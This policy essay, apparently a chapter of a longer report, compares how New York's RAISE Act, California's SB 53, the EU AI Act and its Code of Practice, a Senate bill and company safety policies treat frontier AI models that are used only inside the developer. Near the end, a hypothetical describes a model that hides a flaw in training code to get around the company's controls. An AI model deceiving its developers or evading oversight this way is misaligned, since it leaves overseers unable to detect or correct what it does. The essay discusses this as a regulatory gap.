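New York's biggest advantage may be its regulator. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, will administer the act and can write rules under it. The state attorney general can also enforce parts of the act, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The office might be able to define extensive use, or specify what a summary must contain, without new legislation. Its rules could matter beyond New York if companies find it easiest to prepare one report for every state. Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

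### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission to fine providers from 2 August 2026. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Anthropic could therefore still have duties in Europe for a Claude model that falls outside SB 53.

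Whether those duties cover a model that only staff use depends on how one reads the Act. Its rules for general-purpose models apply when a provider places a model on the market, which sounds like a sale. But under the Act, a company puts an AI system "into service" when it supplies the system for its own use. According to one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, a model should count as placed on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

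Engineers who connect a model to the company's code and tools have usually built such a system, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most internal models in real use. The Act exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research, but they don't think work on the company's next commercial model qualifies. Their reading is plausible but untested. It also concerns internal use within the EU, so a company that used a model only in its American offices would have another argument that the Act doesn't apply.

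The Code of Practice sets out how companies that sign it can meet their duties under the Act, and it handles timing better than the American laws. Signatories must assess risks throughout a model's life, and reassess after certain changes in the computing power or tools the model can use. If a company allowed a coding model to launch training runs, it might have to reassess the model that week instead of waiting for the end of the quarter. However, the company sets its own risk levels and judges whether a change is material, so a series of small changes could escape reassessment, just as it could escape a waiting period.

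Signatories must give regulators a detailed Model Report when they place a model on the market. According to Charnock and colleagues, the report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. For a model that stays inside the company, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly the company's safety framework, which gives only a "high-level description" of its processes.

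This fits poorly with their reading of the Act's scope. If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the company should have to write a Model Report too. A company that wanted to avoid writing one would have a strong reason to dispute the recital, and the correct reading will remain uncertain until the Commission or a court settles the point.

The Code is more useful after an incident, because signatories must report serious ones at any point in a model's life. Kwon and Casper's examples include serious cybersecurity breaches involving models that nobody outside the developer has used. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face might therefore count as a reportable incident in Europe, even though it did not in California.

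### Bills in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the federal bill that Kwon and Casper studied, would give officials far more information than any state law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced models to join an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy, which could request their code, training data and weights. The programme would test for scheming and loss of control, dangers that arise largely from internal use.

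But the bill's main penalty, a ban on deployment by developers that have not complied, would not apply to internal use. The bill defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer", so a company could use a model in its own research for years without triggering the ban. The company would arguably still be breaking its duty to take part, but the department would have to know about the model before it could ask for it.

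The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Congress could also weaken existing rules. In March 2026, the White House urged Congress to override state AI laws, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

Even without a new statute, a federal agency might be able to limit what California learns. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a company's agreement to share models with the government were a contract that required secrecy, the company could argue that it no longer had to tell California about those models. Nobody has reported such a case, but the framework under Executive Order 14409 is secret.

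### What company policies add

SB 53 makes a company's own safety policy partly enforceable, so the policy's wording matters. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared the policies of twelve companies. The table shows how five of those policies dealt with risks that can arise before release.

| Company | Risks from AI that does AI research | Loss of control or misalignment as a separate risk | Conditions for halting development |
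|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | No |

OpenAI's policy had the clearest rule on internal models. If a model reached a "High" level of capability, the company had to secure it during development and add other safeguards before deploying it. If a model reached the "Critical" level, the company had to add those safeguards during development too, whether or not it planned to release the model. In biology, a High model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, while a Critical model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new weapon. Staff could therefore use a High model without the safeguards required for release to customers, provided the company protected it from theft.

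Anthropic's policy used capability thresholds to decide when to strengthen its security and deployment safeguards. Google DeepMind's policy covered both misalignment and AI research, so as written it was the best fit for the dangers of internal use. Meta promised to stop development if it could not reduce a critical risk, but it considered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so a model that sabotaged research would not have met that condition. xAI's policy covered loss of control, but it relied heavily on benchmark scores and set no conditions for halting development.

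Under all five policies, the company makes the decision itself. At OpenAI, for example, an internal advisory group approves the descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm, and these determine what the company tests for. All twelve policies mention some form of accountability, but none gives an outside body a veto.

A company can choose to show outsiders the results of its internal reviews. Anthropic has given outsiders the most access, through its August risk report and the evaluators in its offices. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it also published figures on how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. It wants outside evaluators to monitor such figures. Anthropic tells the public more than SB 53 requires, but it can stop making these extra disclosures at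 any time.

A company can also change its policy on its own, but SB 53 requires it to publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. A company that would risk a penalty for breaking its framework can avoid the penalty by loosening the framework first. The disclosure requirement is still useful, because before 2026 a company could change its policy without explaining why. Journalists and rivals can now compare the two versions and judge the company's reasons.

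### A model that nobody outside ever uses

Suppose a Californian company with offices in New York and Dublin has signed the EU's Code and earns well over $500 million a year. From 1 February to 30 April 2027, several hundred of its engineers across all three places use an unreleased model, trained with 2×10^26 operations, to write training code. The company then withdraws the model because a better one is ready. Nobody outside the company has used it, and nobody has been hurt.

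| Rules | Duty that arises | Who outside could learn of the model | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Follow the company's framework; send a summary of any risk assessment | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |
| RAISE Act | Much the same, and register the company | Department of Financial Services | Probably nothing |
| EU Act and Code | Assess and reduce risks, if the Act covers internal use | European Commission, if the company owes a Model Report | Probably nothing |
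| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, if passed | Provide code, data and weights on request | Department of Energy, if it knows to ask | Nothing |
| Executive Order 14409 | None, because the company plans no release | Nobody | Nothing |
| Company policy | Whatever review the policy requires | Evaluators the company invites | What the company chooses to publish |

Both states could learn about the model late. If the company's summaries were due at the end of January, April, July and October, California would first hear of the model on the day the company withdrew it. The summary might not name the model, and officials would have no test results to check the summary against. By the time they could ask questions, the engineers would already be using a different model.

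Small changes to the example would change the company's legal duties. If training had taken 9×10^25 operations, SB 53's duties would not apply to the model, and New York's probably would not either, though the model would still be above the EU's threshold. If the company had let one bank use the model in the original example for a week, California would have required it to publish a transparency report with summaries of its risk assessments. A week of summarising loan documents for an outside customer would then have led to more public disclosure than three months of using the model to write the code that trains the next one.

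Suppose that in June the engineers find a flaw that the model left in the training code. If the flaw was accidental and caused no catastrophe, the company need not report it to California. If the model had hidden the flaw to get around the company's controls, and this materially raised catastrophic risk, the company would have 15 days to report it. But the company would decide whether the model had deceived it, using records that no official had seen. Any report would be confidential, and the state will publish only anonymous, combined information about incidents once a year.

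The company could then release the successor without mentioning the model that helped build it. SB 53's transparency report covers the risks of the model on sale and doesn't have to list the models that wrote its code. The EU's Model Report covers how the company has used the model it describes, so a report on the successor might also leave out the earlier model.

Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a model does. A rule could apply once a company relies on a model for consequential work, connects it to sensitive systems, or runs it with reduced safeguards. The model in this example would meet the first condition within days, whether or not its use was "extensive". Regulators would still depend on the company to report this truthfully. A limit on the total computing power a model uses at work would be easier to check, but a model could make a few critical changes without reaching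 it.

They also suggest letting regulators restrict a company's releases until it shows that its internal use complies with the rules. Before allowing the successor's release, a regulator could ask which models wrote the successor's training code, who reviewed their work and what the tests found. This would come too late to keep a flaw out of the code, but the company would know from the start that it had to keep those records to be able to sell the successor.
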